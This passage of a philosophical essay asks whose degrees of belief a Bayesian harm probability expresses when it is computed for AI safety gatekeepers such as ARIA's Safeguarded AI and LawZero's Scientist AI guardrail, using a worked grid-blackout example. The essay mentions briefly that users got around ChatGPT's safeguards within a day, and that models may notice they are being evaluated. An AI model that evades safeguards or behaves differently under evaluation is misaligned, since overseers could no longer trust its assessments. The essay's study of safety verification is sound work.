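# Whose Degrees of Belief Does a Machine-Computed Probability of Harm Express?

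## What is a machine-computed probability of harm, and why ask whose it is?

A machine-computed probability of harm is a number that a computer program calculates from a statistical model of the world. It gives the chance that a particular action or AI system will cause some harm that people have specified in advance. Several research groups want to use such numbers as a safety check. Before an AI system acts, the program would compute the probability of harm and block the action if it exceeded a limit. The proposals discussed here are Bayesian, which means the program starts with weights on competing descriptions of the world and revises them as data come in. Statisticians who work this way usually read the weights as somebody's degrees of belief. When software does the calculating and some of the choosing, it is no longer obvious whose beliefs these would be, if anybody's.

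### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups a family of such proposals under one name and criticizes the reliance on testing. Developers mostly check an AI system by trying it out and asking people to provoke failures, and a clean result shows only that nobody found one. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues would like AI to have something closer to civil engineers' theory of structures. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and improvements in that theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

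The framework has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how each action the AI system might take would affect the world. The safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure for determining how far the system meets the specification, given the world model. It produces a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that improves with more computing time.

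An appendix to the paper defines this formally. A world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next (the set may contain just one). A safety specification takes a world model and a policy (the rule by which the AI system picks its actions), and returns a value between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the value lies in a permitted range. The value depends on both the policy and the world model, so replacing the world model can change it even if the AI system stays the same.

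Engineers can write a world model by hand for an aircraft controller. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could do so for a system that deals with human users or the economy, and they expect a machine to learn that model from data. Because ordinary machine learning tends to be confidently wrong in new situations, they favour Bayesian methods, in which the program infers a probability distribution over theories instead of settling on one. They rank world models by how much safety they would give, from level 0 (no model) to level 5 (also no model, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds). Learned models are generally at level 2, or higher if they pass further checks.

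In one footnote, they suppose that the verifier has proved that a system will satisfy its specification for *n* steps, relative to the world model, and that there is reason to believe the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then, they write, "we should believe" that the system will satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and *n* is a million, this lower bound is about 37%. The assurance is poor even though the proof is perfect, because it depends on ε, which measures how far somebody trusts the model. They don't specify who "we" are.

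### Where the work stands in 2026

The largest public programme in this line is *Safeguarded AI*, run by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) with a budget of £59 million. Its original thesis, from early 2024, aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks it against mathematical guarantees. In late 2025 ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems for this purpose. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models now seemed likely to acquire many of the needed abilities soon anyway. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before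 and focuses instead on tools for verifying software, with cybersecurity as the first application. Eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million, and the programme ends in late 2027. Ammann still wants the tools to be able to express, among other specifications, an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened had the system done nothing.

The Bayesian version has moved to LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montréal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Its design goes by the name "Scientist AI", and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the formal case for it. At the centre is a neural network, the Predictor, which estimates how probable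 it is that a given statement is true. A guardrail then puts the Predictor to work on safety: before the system releases an answer or lets another AI system act, the Predictor estimates the probability that doing so would cause a specified harm. If that risk exceeds the risk of withholding the answer by more than a set threshold, the system withholds it. (The comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which makes a difference between two very small probabilities show up clearly.)

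None of this is in use yet. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional piece from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The argument about whose probability it is therefore concerns a design that people can still change.

### Credence, prior, likelihood, posterior

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Credences can't be observed directly, so Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, working separately in the 1920s and 1930s, defined them in terms of betting. Your credence in an event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. If your credence that a system will kill somebody this year is 1 in 10,000, you would pay £1 for a ticket that pays £10,000 if it does. You would also sell that ticket for £1 and accept that you might owe the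 buyer £10,000. The definition therefore requires a person who sets the price and stands to lose money.

A long-run frequency, by contrast, is the share of cases in a long series in which an event occurs, such as the share of car journeys that end in a collision. It doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. A new AI system has no such series, and nobody wants to collect one for the worst harms.

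The Bayesian calculation starts from a set of theories, where a theory is one candidate description of how the world produces data and harm. The prior is the set of probabilities that the theories have before anyone takes the data into account. The likelihood of a theory is the probability that it gives to the data that people then observed. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the probabilities of the theories after the data:

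posterior of a theory = (its prior × its likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all the theories)

The division only makes the results add up to 1, so relative likelihoods are enough. For example, we can do the calculation knowing that one theory made the data ten times as probable as another did, without knowing either probability.

The program averages the probabilities of harm under each theory, using the posteriors as weights. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a vote by a committee of wise people. Each member has a different theory of the world, and one of them has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Each member states how probable harm is, and the committee averages the answers, giving more weight to members whose theories are more plausible given the data. In their system, harm is a yes-or-no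 variable, and each theory gives it a probability in each situation. Because the member who is right may be in a small minority, they spend most of the paper looking for cautious bounds on the probability of harm to use instead of the average.

### The running example

Suppose the operator of an electricity grid wants to let an AI system balance supply and demand for a year, and the specified harm is a blackout that kills somebody. There are three theories of how the system and the grid interact. Theory A puts the yearly probability of the harm at 1 in 1,000,000, theory B at 1 in 10,000 and theory C at 1 in 100. The trial data favour A, with relative likelihoods of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 for A, B and C. Two developers analyse these data using the same three theories and differ only in their priors.

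| | Yearly harm probability | Relative likelihood | Developer One, prior | Developer One, posterior | Developer Two, prior | Developer Two, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.951 | 0.60 | 0.789 |
| Theory B | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.048 | 0.30 | 0.197 |
| Theory C | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| Average | | | 1.1 in 10,000 | 1.6 in 100,000 | 1.0 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 |

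For Developer One, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.90, 0.045 and 0.001, which sum to 0.946. Dividing each product by that sum gives the posterior, and averaging the three yearly probabilities with the posterior as weights gives a harm probability of about 1.6 in 100,000. For Developer Two, the products are 0.60, 0.15 and 0.01, which sum to 0.76, and the same calculation gives a harm probability of about 1.5 in 10,000.

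If a regulator sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, Developer One's system passes and Developer Two's fails, although the system and the evidence are the same. Neither developer has made an arithmetic error or broken a rule of probability.

The bottom row of the table shows that the data cut both developers' probabilities of harm by a factor of nearly seven but left them about nine times apart, as they were before. Theory C ends up with only about 0.1% of Developer One's posterior probability, but it accounts for about 65% of the harm probability because harm is so much more likely if C is true. For Developer Two, C accounts for 87%. The verdict therefore depends mostly on the prior each developer gave to C, the theory both think least likely. Developer One would have to raise C's prior from 1% to a little over 8% (keeping A and B in proportion) to land exactly on the limit. It is hard to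 imagine an argument that would show 1% to be reasonable here and 8% to be foolish.

A second batch of data that favoured the theories in the same ratios would lower Developer Two's figure to about 2.7 in 100,000, well inside the limit. Bengio and colleagues proved in the 2024 paper that, if the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero and the observations are independent draws from it, the posterior eventually concentrates on that theory. But the theorem gives no date by which this will happen, and a regulator has to decide on a particular day with the data available then.

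For weather forecasts, it is fair to ask only whether a probability is accurate and not whose it is, because a forecaster issues hundreds of them and anyone can count how often it rained. The kind of harm in the example is too rare to check this way. If theory B is true, about 6,900 systems would have to run for a year each to give an even chance of seeing a single fatal blackout. The regulator will have approved or refused the system long before then, and the 1.6 in 100,000 will have been supported only by whatever grounds existed for it when the regulator read it.

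### What goes into the number

Six choices stand behind a figure like Developer One's. People make some of them directly, and software makes others under rules that people wrote.

1. The set of theories. Somebody, or something, had to think of theory C. If both developers had left it out, Developer Two's number would have fallen to 2.1 in 100,000 and the system would have passed. This choice need not be a human one: Dalrymple and colleagues describe language models that write candidate theories as computer programs, which human experts may or may not go on to audit.

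2. The prior. A developer can type in 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. With millions of theories nobody can do that, and the developer picks a rule instead, for instance one that gives more weight to theories with shorter descriptions, and lets the software turn the rule into numbers that no human being ever looks at.

3. The likelihood. This can seem like the objective part, the place where the evidence comes in. But accident-free operation could hardly separate theory A from theory B, for the reason that the 6,900 years make plain. The likelihoods in the example must come from other things that the theories predict, such as near misses or voltage readings, and a modeller has to decide how noisy the sensors are and whether two faults in one week count as two pieces of evidence or one. If those decisions had given theory C a relative likelihood of 0.05 in place of 0.1, Developer Two's number would have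 been 8.7 in 100,000, inside the limit.

4. The data. Someone selects which trials, sites and years to include. In the Scientist AI design, software also sorts the material, marking each item either as a direct observation or as a record that some person made some claim. Bengio and colleagues require in the 2026 paper that nobody choose the observations adversarially, and they name a further danger that their theorems do not cover: somebody could engineer the prior or the data so that even a flawless calculation led towards harm.

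5. The definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch one in terms of causes. Roughly, an event causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than a default level and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. The default is part of the model and varies with context, so somebody has to supply it. Is the default for a household on the grid an uninterrupted supply, or the two or three power cuts a year that it is used to? In the example the harm is a death, which looks clearer, until someone asks about a patient whose home ventilator failed some hours into the blackout. A narrower reading that halved all three yearly probabilities would bring Developer Two to 7.6 in 100,000.

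6. The method of approximation. With three theories, anyone can do the sum on paper. With a realistic number, exact Bayesian calculation is usually out of reach, and a neural network or a sampling procedure estimates the result, so that the figure on the screen may differ from the one that the other five choices imply.

This list omits the limit of 1 in 10,000 because the limit doesn't affect the harm probability. It sets how much risk is acceptable, and Dalrymple and colleagues hold that society should ideally settle such criteria by collective deliberation. Even if that deliberation produced the right limit, the choice of prior would still decide whether the system ran.

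### Whose number, and three questions about it

The owner of a harm probability is the person or body whose credence it expresses. There are four candidates, and each has some support in the literature.

The probability could express the beliefs of the developers, who chose the inputs or the rules that generated them. Dalrymple and colleagues write that world models help to bring out the assumptions of a system's designers, and on that view the 1.6 in 100,000 is what Developer One thinks, worked out carefully. The probability could also express the beliefs of the institution that certifies the result. They also expect a regulator to examine the developer's assumptions and challenge any that society would not accept. A regulator that has done this and signed the certificate seems to have adopted the number as its own in some sense.

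The belief might instead be the machine's. Bengio, in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes a system that would "report its beliefs honestly", and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest testing a learned world model by checking whether it "assigns sufficient credence" to models that human scientists have proposed. These may be figures of speech. In a more abstract version of the idea, the belief belongs to an ideal reasoner with the same prior and data and as much computing power as it needs, and the machine only approximates that belief.

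The last possibility is that the probability expresses nobody's degree of belief. Bengio and colleagues describe the Predictor's outputs as "fixed by the prior, model class, and data". Taken at face value, this makes a harm probability the result of a calculation, and someone can correctly calculate a probability from three imaginary theories without believing the result.

This question of ownership is easily confused with two others. One is whether anybody should act on the number, by switching the system on or keeping it off. The other is who is accountable for the number if the blackout happens, which could mean having to explain the choices behind it, pay compensation or lose a licence. People who ask "whose probability is this?" often seem to want all three answers at once, and in ordinary cases they get them. For example, a surgeon who puts the risk of an operation at 2% believes the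 figure, acts on it and is accountable for it.

With a machine-computed number, the answers to these questions can differ. Suppose the regulator's rule book prescribes Developer One's prior for every grid system, and no one at the regulator or either company would bet at the resulting odds. The number then expresses no living person's credence. The regulator might still do well to act on it, since a fixed prior treats every applicant alike and stops developers from shopping for a convenient one. The regulator has also endorsed the number by publicly committing to rely on it and defend it, which doesn't require anyone to believe it. If people die, a court is unlikely to care much whether the officials would have taken the bet. An engineer at Developer Two, by contrast, may sincerely believe that the risk is 1.5 in 10,000 but have no say in whether the system runs and no duty to answer for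 it afterwards.

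## Is it the belief of the developers who chose the prior and the likelihood?

The developers are the obvious first candidates because, on one well-established reading of Bayesian statistics, a person's beliefs enter the calculation through the theories, the prior and the likelihood.

### Probability as one person's judgement

Subjective Bayesians, among them de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage, hold that uncertainty always belongs to an individual. Williamson and Goldstein (2015) explain in *Posterior Belief Assessment* that in de Finetti's theory every expectation is the judgement of a specified person, and "objective probability" can mean at most that the members of a group happen to agree. In *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, the statistician Michael Goldstein (2006) applies this view to scientific work, arguing that every statement of uncertainty in an analysis, in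 the likelihood as well as the prior, should be "a well sourced statement of belief by an individual".

Goldstein illustrates the point with two experiments. Joan tastes ten cups of tea and correctly says whether the milk went in first for nine of them. Harry, who claims extrasensory perception, correctly forecasts nine out of ten coin flips. A traditional analysis would treat the two results identically. Goldstein is fairly convinced by Joan and unconvinced by Harry, and a Bayesian analysis traces the difference to a low prior for extrasensory perception and a higher one for cheating or a flawed experiment. A reader who disagrees can identify exactly which number they dispute. The two developers of the grid system can do the same, since most of their disagreement comes from the prior on theory C.

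This argument still applies when a machine does the arithmetic. Goldstein and colleagues worked with the telecommunications company BT on software testing. Experienced testers there knew a good deal about how a program was likely to fail, but couldn't work out in their heads what one successful test implied about all the tests they hadn't run. The researchers put the testers' beliefs into a network of linked probabilities and used a computer to choose the tests. Eight tests chosen this way were together more efficient than 233 that the testing team had designed. There is a good case that the computed probabilities of remaining faults were the testers' own, because the testers had supplied the judgements and the program had only worked out what followed from them. If every machine-computed probability of harm were produced this way, it would express the developers' beliefs.

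### Ownership and faithfulness

The philosopher Wendy Parker made this idea a requirement. Climate scientists often run a group of different climate models and convert the spread of their results into a probability. In *Whose Probabilities?*, Parker (2010) took a middle position between supporters and opponents of this practice and set conditions on it, including ownership. In *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*, Parker and Risbey (2015) called a similar condition "faithfulness", meaning that a report of uncertainty should accurately describe how uncertain the person making it thinks the matter is. Their reason is that people who ask for such a report ordinarily want the expert's own informed judgement. They also require completeness, meaning that the report should cover all significant sources of uncertainty and all the available evidence.

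Parker and Risbey's example of a failure is UKCP09, a set of climate projections British scientists published in 2009. It gave precise probabilities for many quantities, including the change in rainfall on London's wettest summer day in the 2080s. Parker and Risbey think it clear that nobody knew enough to justify precise probabilities for some of these. Scientists who believe the evidence supports only a wide range of probabilities, but report a single one because the format requires it, are not reporting what they believe.

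Reporting a single number instead of a range can change a decision. Suppose a policymaker will act only if the probability of an event exceeds 0.65. A report of 0.70 is enough to act on, but a report of "0.6 to 0.8" might not be, even if the range is what the expert really thinks. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 is in the same position.

Experts sometimes don't accept a computed probability as their own. For its fourth assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviewed formal studies that gave 5–95% probability ranges for future warming. Its experts published ranges that were wider than many of these, yet described them only as "likely", meaning a probability above 0.66. In the fifth assessment, they downgraded several conclusions from above 0.9 to above 0.66. They departed from the computed figures because they thought the formal analyses had left out some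 of the uncertainty. This seems to me the clearest available evidence that experts can rely on a calculation without sharing the credence it produces.

Parker and Risbey suggest two questions to help expose an unfaithful report: whether the expert can defend the ends of the range, and how surprised the expert would be if the true value lay 10% beyond the top of it. The same test works for a prior. A developer who sincerely gives theory C a probability of 1% should be about as surprised to find it true as to guess a stranger's two-digit number on the first try. If the developer would hardly be surprised, the 1% was not their degree of belief.

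### Priors that developers do not hold

Many priors would fail this test. Goldstein, who defends the subjective approach, admits that analysts find it hard to specify their beliefs in the detail that a Bayesian calculation requires. They fall back on conventional forms that often bear "only a limited relation" to what they believe, and the resulting analysis then reflects their judgement only to a limited extent.

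Even a prior that looks reasonable can imply things its author would reject. Suppose a developer models a system with 100 components and gives each of them, independently, a 1% chance of a serious defect. Together, these small chances imply a 63% chance that at least one component is defective. If the developer thinks the system is probably sound, the prior contradicts that belief. Someone may notice this with 100 components, but nobody can go through all the implications of a prior over millions of theories.

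A defender of the developers could reply that people are committed to whatever follows from their beliefs, whether or not they have worked it out. This is partly right, and it is why the BT testers have a good claim to their probabilities. But people who discover an unwelcome consequence often give up the premise. The developer in the example would probably lower the 1% rather than accept the 63%. It is premature to call the output a person's belief until that person has looked at it and decided to keep the inputs.

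The division of labour makes this harder. In *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Parker discusses the philosopher Eric Winsberg's argument about climate models, which many people build over decades. To correct for all the choices made in building such a model, a scientist would have to judge how each one should affect his or her degree of belief. Winsberg thinks this is infeasible, because other people made many of the choices, the choices interact, and a typical scientist is expert in only one or two of the areas involved. His main concern is that social values influence the choices. Parker replies that practical considerations often decide them instead. For example, a team may add one physical process before another because it already has the computer code. This is a fair reply about values, but it doesn't support the view that the probability expresses the developers'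 belief, because a choice made for that reason expresses no belief about the climate.

People can also pass on a probability without examining it. Goldstein recalls the paediatrician Roy Meadow, who told an English court that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like the defendant's was 1 in 73 million. The figure apparently came from squaring the chance of a single death, about 1 in 8,500, which is correct only if the two deaths are independent. The mother was wrongly imprisoned. Meadow later said he had been quoting statistics from a study by experts he respected and "wasn't pretending to be a statistician". Goldstein worries that a more elaborate analysis could contain essentially the same error where it would be much harder to find.

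Even a developer who sincerely holds both the prior and the likelihood may not believe the probability computed from them. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a theory on the supposition that certain data arrive, which may differ from what the developer believes once they do arrive. A well-known argument shows that people who fix some other updating rule in advance, based only on their current beliefs and the data, can be made to accept bets that lose money whatever happens. But by the time the trial of the grid system ends, the developer may also have read a new paper or thought harder about the sensors, and no rule fixed in advance covers that. Goldstein can't remember seeing a non-trivial Bayesian analysis in which anyone's beliefs changed by the formal rule alone.

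### Priors proposed by language models

In the cases so far, the developers have at least picked the numbers or the rules. Since 2025, several research groups have had language models pick them instead.

Some of these systems are meant as translators. *LLM-BI* (2025) describes a language model that converts a user's ordinary-English description of their beliefs and problem into a prior and a likelihood, so that people without statistical training can build Bayesian models. If the user has definite beliefs and the translation is accurate, the resulting probability could still be the user's credence. But a user without statistical training would struggle to check the translation.

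In other work, the knowledge behind the prior comes from the language model itself. In *Using large language models to suggest informative prior distributions*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for priors on how strongly factors such as age, sex and cholesterol affect the risk of heart disease. All three got the direction of every effect right. Each produced a fairly confident set of priors and a more cautious one, and rated the confident set as more trustworthy. They then measured how much each prior conflicted with real patient data, on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement. For the effect of sex, the scores ranged from 1.7 to 18. On average, the cautious sets did better for Claude and Gemini and worse for ChatGPT, whose cautious priors were so wide that they carried little information. Later models may well do better, but a developer doesn't form a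 belief about heart disease just by using Gemini's prior when Claude's was also available.

*LLM-Prior* (2025) also pools the priors of several such agents into one group prior by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities. The group prior need not match any agent's prior, let alone that of the person who started the program.

The same thing is happening in models of the risks from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of how criminals or states might use AI in cyberattacks. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), gives an example of the questions put to experts: if a certain coding task is the hardest that an AI system can solve, how likely is it that a crime group with full access to the system could develop a given type of malware? One risk model needed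 up to 50 such estimates from each expert. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to work through a single model.

For the thousands of estimates across the whole set, Murray and colleagues experimented with having Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts. One human expert then checked the resulting estimates of AI's effect for implausible ones. This check is useful, but accepting an estimate as plausible is weaker than believing it. A reviewer might accept 3% but have answered 8% if asked first. In the risk model that both groups estimated, the simulated experts put the total risk lower than the human experts did and were less uncertain about it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, so they don't seem to claim them as settled credences either.

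In a traditional Delphi study, experts give estimates with reasons, a mediator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave all these roles to language models, with "no human involvement beyond problem specification". They tested the panels on quantities that can be checked, the rates at which various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, and the estimates of the two strongest models correlated with the true rates at between 0.91 and 0.98. On another set of questions, though, changing the invented expert moved a first-round estimate by 2.4 percentage points, and changing the underlying language model moved it by 4.8. After the panel's discussion, the expert made a difference of only 0.5 points, but the model still made a difference of 4.4. So the final number depends quite heavily on which language model the developer chooses.

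Developers could adopt a prior as their own belief by deferring to the language model that proposed it, just as someone who completely trusts a weather forecaster comes to believe 30% on hearing a forecast of 30%. Lorenz and Fritz's records of each panel's reasoning would help, since they show what an estimate rests on. In one case, the records showed that most of the simulated experts had misread an ambiguous question about ransom payments, and a clearer question brought the estimates back into line.

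But deference needs grounds that apply to the case at hand. In the checkable tests, the two strongest models were off by about 5 percentage points on average. That error is small for a success rate of 40%, but for the prior on theory C it would be most of the distance between 1%, where Developer One's system passes comfortably, and 8%, where it reaches the limit. Nobody has shown that language models can distinguish 1% from 8% for an event that has never happened. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that it is circular to use language models to estimate the risks of systems built on the same architecture, particularly once the models become aware that they are taking part in an evaluation.

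### What an analyst can believe after an analysis

Williamson and Goldstein accept that analysts don't believe their own models and ask what the analysts can still conclude. Their example is NEMO, a computer simulator that calculates ocean temperatures from 21 settings whose best values nobody knows. One run takes about two days on a supercomputer, so they use a statistical approximation, called an emulator, to estimate what NEMO would produce at settings they haven't tried. They then add a term for the difference between the simulator and the real ocean.

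Williamson and Goldstein believe neither the prior nor the likelihood in this model. Some of the parameters in the prior are so abstract that an ocean scientist would struggle to say what they mean, and the choice of distribution for one of them was partly arbitrary, since another standard distribution would have done as well. In the likelihood, the gap between simulator and ocean is a separate quantity to be added on, and if this were true the reconstructed ocean would break the equations of fluid motion. The model also assumes that the emulator's errors behave similarly everywhere, largely because this makes the computation easier. Williamson and Goldstein still regard the model as informative, and they set out to say precisely how something can be informative about your beliefs without expressing them.

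De Finetti defined your expectation of a quantity *X* as the number *c* you would choose if you faced a penalty of (*X* − *c*)² once you learned the value of *X*. A probability is the expectation of *X* when *X* is 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a probability of harm is an expectation too.

Let Pₜ(*X*) be the expectation of *X* that you will actually hold at a later time *t*, when you have seen the data and thought about them. Under the temporal sure preference principle, if you are sure that at time *t* you will prefer one small random penalty to another, you shouldn't prefer the other one today. This is a weak requirement, since people are rarely sure of their future preferences, but there is one case where it applies. Take any number *W* that you will know by time *t*, such as the output of a Bayesian program. At time *t* you will prefer the penalty based on Pₜ(*X*) to the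 penalty based on *W*, because Pₜ(*X*) is by definition the number you will choose. The principle then implies that today you must expect your later judgement to be at least as close to the truth as the program's output.

From this it follows that *X* splits into parts:

*X* = E[*X*] + (E[*X*|*D*] − E[*X*]) + (Pₜ(*X*) − E[*X*|*D*]) + (*X* − Pₜ(*X*))

Here E[*X*] is your expectation today and E[*X*|*D*] is the result of the formal analysis with data *D*. The first bracket is what the formal analysis contributes. The second is what your later judgement adds to it, through further information or second thoughts. The third is the remainder, the error that your later judgement still contains. As arithmetic the equation is trivial, because the terms cancel. What the principle adds is that each bracket has an expectation of zero and that none of them is correlated with the others, so the variances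 (the expected squared sizes of the brackets) add up:

Var[*X*] = Var[E[*X*|*D*] − E[*X*]] + Var[Pₜ(*X*) − E[*X*|*D*]] + Var[*X* − Pₜ(*X*)]

The formal posterior is therefore a forecast of what you will believe, just as your later belief is a forecast of the world, and like other forecasts it has some error.

This split still assumes that the probabilities in the formal analysis are your own. To drop the assumption, Williamson and Goldstein treat the output of an analysis as one more piece of evidence. You run the analysis with your preferred prior and likelihood and then again with alternatives that you wouldn't rule out. Let *y* be the quantity you care about and *G* the list of answers that these analyses give. The posterior belief assessment is

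assessment of *y* = E[*y*] + Cov[*y*, *G*] × Var[*G*]⁻¹ × (*G* − E[*G*])

E[*y*] is what you expected before any analysis, and *G* − E[*G*] is the difference between the answers and what you expected them to be. The terms between them, the covariance of *y* with the answers and the inverse of the answers' variance, determine how much you should revise your expectation of *y*. Suppose there is only one analysis, you expected both the temperature and the program's answer to be 3.0 °C, and your variance and covariance give a factor of 0.75. If the program's answer is 3.2 °C, you revise your expectation of the temperature to 3.15 °C.

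They prove that the assessment is at least as close as the original analysis to both the true value of *y* and Pₜ(*y*), your own later judgement. Closeness here is measured by the expected squared difference, as you judge it now. The formula gives the best estimate, by this measure, that you can make by multiplying the answers by fixed numbers and adding them to a constant. Using the original answer alone is one of the options, so the best option can't be further from the true value. The second claim follows because the error of your later judgement is uncorrelated with everything you will know by time *t*. The expected squared error of either estimate is therefore the expected squared error of your later judgement plus the expected squared difference between the estimate and that judgement. The first term is the same for both estimates, so the one closer to the true value is also closer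 to your later judgement.

The familiar alternative is to put probabilities on the rival models and average them, as in the running example's harm probability. Williamson and Goldstein object that this requires you to believe that one of the models is true, and in their case they know that none of them is. It also requires a new set of prior probabilities, and someone can again ask whether you believe those.

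### The ocean temperature

Williamson and Goldstein tried the method on the average temperature of the world's oceans at a depth of about 1,400 metres. They used measurements from four other depths and pretended not to have the one they were predicting.

There were in principle infinitely many alternative analyses, because some settings vary continuously. They grouped the alternatives into six classes, one for each combination of three kinds of emulator and two views of how far the simulator might differ from the real ocean. They had no opinion in advance about how one analysis would differ from another within a class, so they could use a few to represent the rest. They ran 72 analyses, 32 from the largest class and 8 from each of the other five.

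They also needed the expectations, variances and covariances in the formula. To get these, they generated 13,000 simulated oceans with simulated measurements and ran shortened versions of all 72 analyses on each one. A cluster of 1,000 processor cores at Durham University finished the 936,000 analyses within a day.

The original analysis gave 2.951 °C and the posterior belief assessment gave 2.921 °C. The difference is less than one standard deviation, so the additional analyses changed the original estimate little. Williamson and Goldstein calculate that they removed at least 14.0% of the uncertainty, measured as variance, that remained after the original analysis.

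They acknowledge a gap in the demonstration. The formula is supposed to start from what a person expects the temperature to be and how variable that person thinks it is. They had no ocean expert available, so they drew the imaginary temperatures from the same statistical models they had just said they didn't believe. This is reasonable for an illustration, but it means that the 2.921 °C has no firmer connection to anybody's beliefs about the ocean than those models have. In a real application, they would prefer to ask an expert.

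### What the developers could claim, and the cost

The method lets developers reach a number that they can honestly call their own, or nearly their own. That number is the assessment, and the machine's posterior is only part of the evidence for it. In the ocean example, the original analysis had a coefficient of only 0.133 in the final formula. A developer who has done the work could say, "The program computed 1.6 in 100,000, but after comparing that with the alternatives, we believe a different number."

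This takes considerable work, because somebody has to list the alternatives that a reasonable person wouldn't rule out and state some expectations about the harm directly. But the developers then need only a handful of judgements about a quantity they understand, instead of a full set of probabilities for parameters they don't. Language models might be more useful for listing alternatives than for supplying a single prior, since they can propose dozens quickly. Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest grouping these alternatives by the language model that produced them, because the invented personas made so little difference.

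The formula is harder to apply to rare harms than to ocean temperatures, partly because its result can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the developers expected both the harm probability and the program's answer to be 1 in 10,000, their factor is 1.5, and the answer is 1 in 100,000. The formula then gives a probability below zero. Squared distance is also a poor measure of closeness at this scale. If your considered judgement would be 1 in 10,000, estimates of 2 in 10,000 and zero are equally close to it, although a regulator would treat them very differently. Someone could probably adapt the method, for example by working with the logarithm of each theory's harm probability, but it would then estimate a different quantity, and the developers would need to state their expectations about that quantity instead.

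The hardest case is LawZero's guardrail, which would need a new harm probability for each action it checked. Developers could fix the numbers in the formula beforehand and let software apply it to every action. But the theorem's second part guarantees closeness to a judgement that a person will make later, and no person will ever make one for nearly all these actions. The developers may believe, perhaps with good evidence, that the guardrail is reliable on the whole, but they can believe this without having any credence about whether the action it just approved will kill someone.

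## Is it the belief of the institution that certifies it?

If a regulator certifies the grid system at 1.6 in 100,000, people will naturally say that the regulator thinks the risk is 1.6 in 100,000. Whether this is literally true depends on what it takes for a group to have a degree of belief. Parker and Risbey faced this problem when they required reports of uncertainty to match what the reporter believes. Experts often assess uncertainty in groups, and some still disagree after long and open-minded discussion. Parker and Risbey ask whether "the group's" uncertainty exists in that situation, call the matter controversial, and consider only reports by individuals.

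### Three accounts of group belief

On the simplest account, a group's belief is a summary of its members' beliefs. A regulator believes that the system is safe if all or most of its officials do, and its credence is something like the average of theirs. This account fits a certified number badly, because a regulator may certify one when only four people there have read the developer's calculation and the other three hundred have no opinion about theory C.

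The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, a critic of the summary account since the 1980s, argues that a group doesn't necessarily believe something even when all its members do. A college's food committee and library committee might have exactly the same members, all of whom think that the students eat too much starch. If they have settled the point at a meeting of the food committee, the food committee believes it, but it would be strange to say that the library committee does.

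On Gilbert's own account, a group believes something when its members jointly commit to accepting it as a body. A member who then contradicts it in the group's name owes the others an explanation, but no member has to believe it personally. This account fits a regulator better, because boards adopt positions by vote and officials defend them in public whatever they privately think. If the board has adopted 1.6 in 100,000, that is the regulator's belief, even though a developer's software calculated it.

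K. Brad Wray, another philosopher, objected in 2001 that Gilbert is describing acceptance rather than belief. People can accept a claim for some purpose, as a barrister accepts a client's story, but they can't come to believe it just by deciding to. A board that adopts a number because the licence is due the next day seems to be accepting it in the same way.

Which statement the board adopts also matters. A certificate could state that the yearly risk is 1.6 in 100,000, or only that the applicant followed the approved method and the result came out below the limit. A cautious legal department would probably prefer the second, weaker statement. Officials who sign it commit themselves only to a view about the applicant's procedure, and they could defend it in good conscience even if they thought theory C far more probable than Developer One does.

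In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit start from how an organisation behaves. They count a group as an agent if it represents the world in some way, has goals, and acts on both with reasonable consistency. Such a group needs a procedure for forming its attitudes, and simple majority voting isn't enough. Suppose the regulator certifies a system only if the list of theories is adequate and the sensor data are sound, and that three officials vote.

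| | Are the theories adequate? | Are the data sound? | Certify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
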